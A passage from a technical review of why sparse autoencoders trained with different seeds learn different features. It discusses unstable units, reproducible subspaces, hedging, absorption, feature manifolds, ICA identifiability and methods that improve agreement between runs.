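| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAE had almost no unstable units but reconstructed the activations less well. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable units, but used more active units per token. So some of the disagreement comes from the TopK rule rather than the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried a loss that gives low-variance directions more weight, much as whitening does. This reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

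### A reproducible subspace with arbitrary axes

A unit that appears in only one run might be noise. Alternatively, every run might learn the same region of activation space but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such a region.

The effective rank of a set of decoder columns is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. It was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable units and about 80% for stable units. Part of this gap could arise because there are fewer unstable units. The comparison between runs is stronger evidence. The leading directions of one run's unstable columns closely fit the unstable columns of other runs, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable columns in one run worked almost as well on another.

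The shared subspace has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. If each run placed about 1,600 columns in it at random, a column's best match in another run would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. So if each run chose its axes within this subspace arbitrarily, that alone would keep units from reappearing in other runs.

A synthetic model produced the same pattern. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80 general features, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

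This resembles the earlier result for Gaussian sources, where the data determine only the subspace. But a subspace can be reproducible and its axes unstable even when the activity within it is far from Gaussian, as in the synthetic model, where each feature is either on or off. If the features were fully independent, the identifiability theorem for overcomplete mixtures would guarantee that the data determine all 20 directions in the plane, as long as no two lie along the same line.

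The guarantee based on sparsity fails here. As with the triangle, it allows only one active feature in a plane, but about half of the data vectors contain two or more. The SAEs may therefore miss directions that the data determine. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions by clustering the inputs on which only one unstable unit was active, which suggests that the data contained the information needed to find them.

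Ambiguity within the plane can't fully explain the disagreement, even in this model. If twenty columns were spread around a plane, each would almost always have a neighbour within 46 degrees in another run, and so would count as reappearing. Many of the learned columns must therefore bunch together or point partly out of the plane.

We can't tell from the low activation frequency of GPT-2's unstable units whether the underlying activity is Gaussian. A unit that switches on when a Gaussian variable exceeds 2.9 standard deviations is also active on about 0.18% of inputs. To show that the activity is near-Gaussian, one would have to project the activations onto the subspace, whiten them, and find that no measurable higher cumulant varies with direction. Gerasimov and colleagues treat arbitrary axes as one mechanism for instability and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable unit.

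### Better training and more data

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the SAE loss, which has many local minima. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better training method can achieve. Its method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate search for each vector's coefficients, as in classical dictionary learning. It then re-estimates the sizes of the chosen coefficients without the sparsity penalty, which would shrink them. A further penalty discourages dictionary columns that are active together from becoming too similar.

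The synthetic tests of ConSDL used 3,072 to 12,288 independently selected features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. ConSDL recovered the directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others. When the features were equally common, the average cosine between a TopK SAE's columns and the true directions was 0.98 for 3,072 features but 0.18 for 12,288. The classical method tested earlier had already failed at 5,000 features. The data determined the features in all these cases, so the SAEs' errors came from training.

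On activations from two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL runs agreed with an average cosine of 0.84 between matched columns. This is 18% better than the average of six SAE types but only 2% better than the best of them. For the coefficients, the gain over the best SAE was 13%. ConSDL handles the synthetic data almost perfectly, but its runs on real activations still disagree, which suggests that these activations are harder to decompose or don't fit the model of sparse linear features. ConSDL was also no better overall at sparse probing, and it takes more compute to train.

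SAEs also agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with limited data and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of units that were shared by Paulo and Belrose's definition.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

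The SAEs with the smallest budget reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAEs, using a hundredth of the training data, but shared hardly any units with them.

These figures don't measure agreement between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, the percentages probably overstate how much independent runs would agree. Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the seed while increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable units fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so in their setting more data reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it.

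### Correlated and nested features

SAEs don't handle correlated features well. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few units blends correlated features together, which they call hedging.

Their simplest case is an SAE with one unit and two perpendicular features of strength 1, where the second feature, the child, occurs only when the first, the parent, is present. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. If the unit's encoder and decoder point the same way and there is no sparsity penalty, reconstruction is best along the leading eigenvector of

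E[xxᵀ] = [0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1]

which lies 17 degrees from the parent, towards the child. If the parent occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the angle is 40 degrees. The one-unit SAE is in effect doing PCA without subtracting the mean, and it returns a blend for the same reason. Adding a sparsity penalty did not remove the problem. When Chanin and colleagues made two features less likely to occur together than apart, the unit acquired a negative component of the other feature.

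Hedging alone doesn't make runs disagree, since in this example every run that reaches the minimum finds the same blend. More data and better training would only bring the runs closer to the same wrong direction. In a larger SAE, however, the starting weights may affect which features get their own units, and therefore which blends form.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 units to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old column had absorbed part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new unit represents the feature. The old columns did shift more along the new units' directions than along random ones. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer but was still present at 65,536.

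Wider SAEs have a different problem with nested features, called absorption. As in the earlier base64 example, a general unit stays off when a more specific one is active. Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower, so changing the width can't solve both.

Absorption could make runs disagree if the general unit stayed off for different cases in each run. Paulo and Belrose doubt it is the main cause. Absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active units, but both changes made their SAEs agree more. They also found no sign of absorption in the SAEs they trained, though the available test may not suit the kind of layer they studied.

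### Features with several dimensions

Some features may take more than one direction to represent. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can approximate a circle with several columns, each covering one arc. Rotating all the columns by the same angle gives an equally good approximation, so the data don't determine which set of columns the SAE learns.

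Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added units, up to several dozen. A common circular feature can therefore take up units that would otherwise represent rarer features.

To study this competition, they assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving a feature n units reduces its loss to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N units discovers grows only as

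N^((1+β)/(1+α))

which is an ever smaller fraction of N. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took so many units that an SAE with 100 million units discovered only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra units.

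They didn't compare seeds, and a circle is unlikely to produce units that don't reappear in other runs. If each run has four or more evenly spaced columns on the circle, every column is within 45 degrees of one in any other run and so passes the usual test. A feature that fills many dimensions could produce units that don't reappear, because covering a high-dimensional sphere that closely requires an enormous number of columns.

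### What ICA theory allows

ICA theory offers some help when sources are dependent. *Correlated strengths* are the easiest case. Let two sources share a random scale τ, like the common volume control in the earlier example:

s₁ = τη₁,  s₂ = τη₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of τ, with mean zero, variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, and E[τ²] = 1. The sources are uncorrelated but dependent. If we rotate them by an angle θ, the fourth-order cumulant that takes the first output three times and the second output once is

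−(k/4) E[τ⁴] sin(4θ)

This cumulant is zero along the source axes and, if k isn't zero, at only one other place, halfway between them. When k is positive, the axes are also the directions of greatest kurtosis, which rules out the halfway solution. If η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian, k is zero and the cumulant vanishes at every angle, as in the rotation-invariant cloud described earlier. The axes can therefore be identified despite a shared scale, as long as the variables it multiplies are non-Gaussian.

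*Non-Independent Components Analysis* generalises this approach. Independence makes every entry of a higher-order cumulant tensor zero except those that repeat a single index. The paper shows that requiring zeros only where some index appears an odd number of times can be enough. Sources can then share a scale, or have separate scales that depend on common causes. Ribot and colleagues constrain even fewer entries, only those in which one index appears once and another fills all the remaining places. Their algorithm searches for the rotation that brings those entries closest to zero.

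These results apply to data in which features become stronger or weaker together but are otherwise unrelated, so they don't cover features like French and Paris. For such features, a more modest goal is to find groups that are independent of each other and accept that the axes within each group may stay undetermined. A subspace that reappears across SAE runs might be such a group, but showing this would require testing whether it is independent of the rest of the activations.

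### The same dictionary with different activations

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for SAEs in terms of repeated training. Let f and f′ be the encoders of two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, and let D and D′ be their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the units and flipping some signs with a matrix Π,

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

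for small ε₁ and ε₂. This definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on any network.

The two conditions are separate because runs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which units are active. Suppose both runs learn columns along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The point (1, 1) can then be represented with the first two columns or with the third alone, and the two encoders may differ in which they use. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues mentioned at the start shows that some dictionaries allow such a disagreement for every continuous sparse encoder.

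The restricted isometry property would rule this out, but no one can check it for every combination of columns in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur, namely the units active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. This is their approximate restricted isometry condition. To see why it helps, let z and z′ be two codes for the same x that both reconstruct it to within a distance e. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2e. If the condition holds with constant δ for the units active in either code,

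‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e/√(1 − δ)

so accurate reconstruction forces the codes to be close. Under further assumptions, including that no two features always occur together, they prove that both the dictionaries and the codes of two runs converge as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Real SAEs are some way from that limit. Those trained on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 on activation vectors scaled to length one.

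The TopK SAE was changed in three steps based on this theory. The first allowed negative coefficients, the second added a penalty that encourages the isometry condition, and the third replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table compares pairs of runs. Code overlap is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic: column cosine | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: column cosine | Pythia: code overlap |
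|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible, but this test favours it because the true coefficients could be negative and ordinary TopK SAEs can't represent negative coefficients with a single column. On Pythia, allowing negative coefficients accounted for all the improvement. Of the 40 units active per token, the typical number active in both runs rose from about 23 to 31. The isometry penalty then reduced this overlap, although it helped a vision model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but brought agreement slightly below that of the original SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

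Differences in activations matter most when researchers edit a network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a unit's contribution from a vision model's activations, then separately removed the contribution of its match from another run. Each removal changed the model's output, and a match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. No pair passed when the second SAE had random, untrained directions.

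At the edited layer itself, the same error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two columns, ρ is the cosine between the two units' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.7, this is at least 0.51 even if the two units are active on exactly the same inputs. Two units can therefore count as the same feature in most seed studies and still produce quite different edits. In Li's experiments, the error at the edited layer predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for at least 98.7% of matched pairs.

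### When runs agree on the wrong features

Any two runs that recover the true features must agree, so reliable recovery requires agreement between runs. But agreement doesn't guarantee recovery, because runs can make the same mistakes, as they do in hedging.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) show the difference in a small experiment in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with 100 features, five active at a time, in 80 dimensions. They also trained a version that ranks its units and is trained to reconstruct the data as well as possible from the first unit alone, the first two, and so on. The figures are average cosines between matched columns.

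| SAE | Between runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If the errors in two runs were unrelated, the cosine between matched columns would be roughly the product of their cosines with the true direction. For the ordered SAE, that product is 0.66, the same as the observed agreement. For the standard SAE, it is 0.23, well below the observed 0.57, so the standard SAE runs must have shared many errors.

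Duplicate columns can also inflate agreement. When Choi and colleagues used per-vector search on a vision model without their other two changes, matched columns had an average cosine of 0.84 between runs, but three-quarters of the 12,288 columns were duplicates. The complete method removed all but one of the duplicates, and the average fell to 0.78. Shared starting weights may inflate agreement too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may partly explain similarities between those SAEs.

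Agreement is still useful evidence when these causes are absent. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any of the units reappeared with a different seed, even though automated descriptions of them could score highly. Heap and colleagues had already found that such descriptions could score highly for other random networks.
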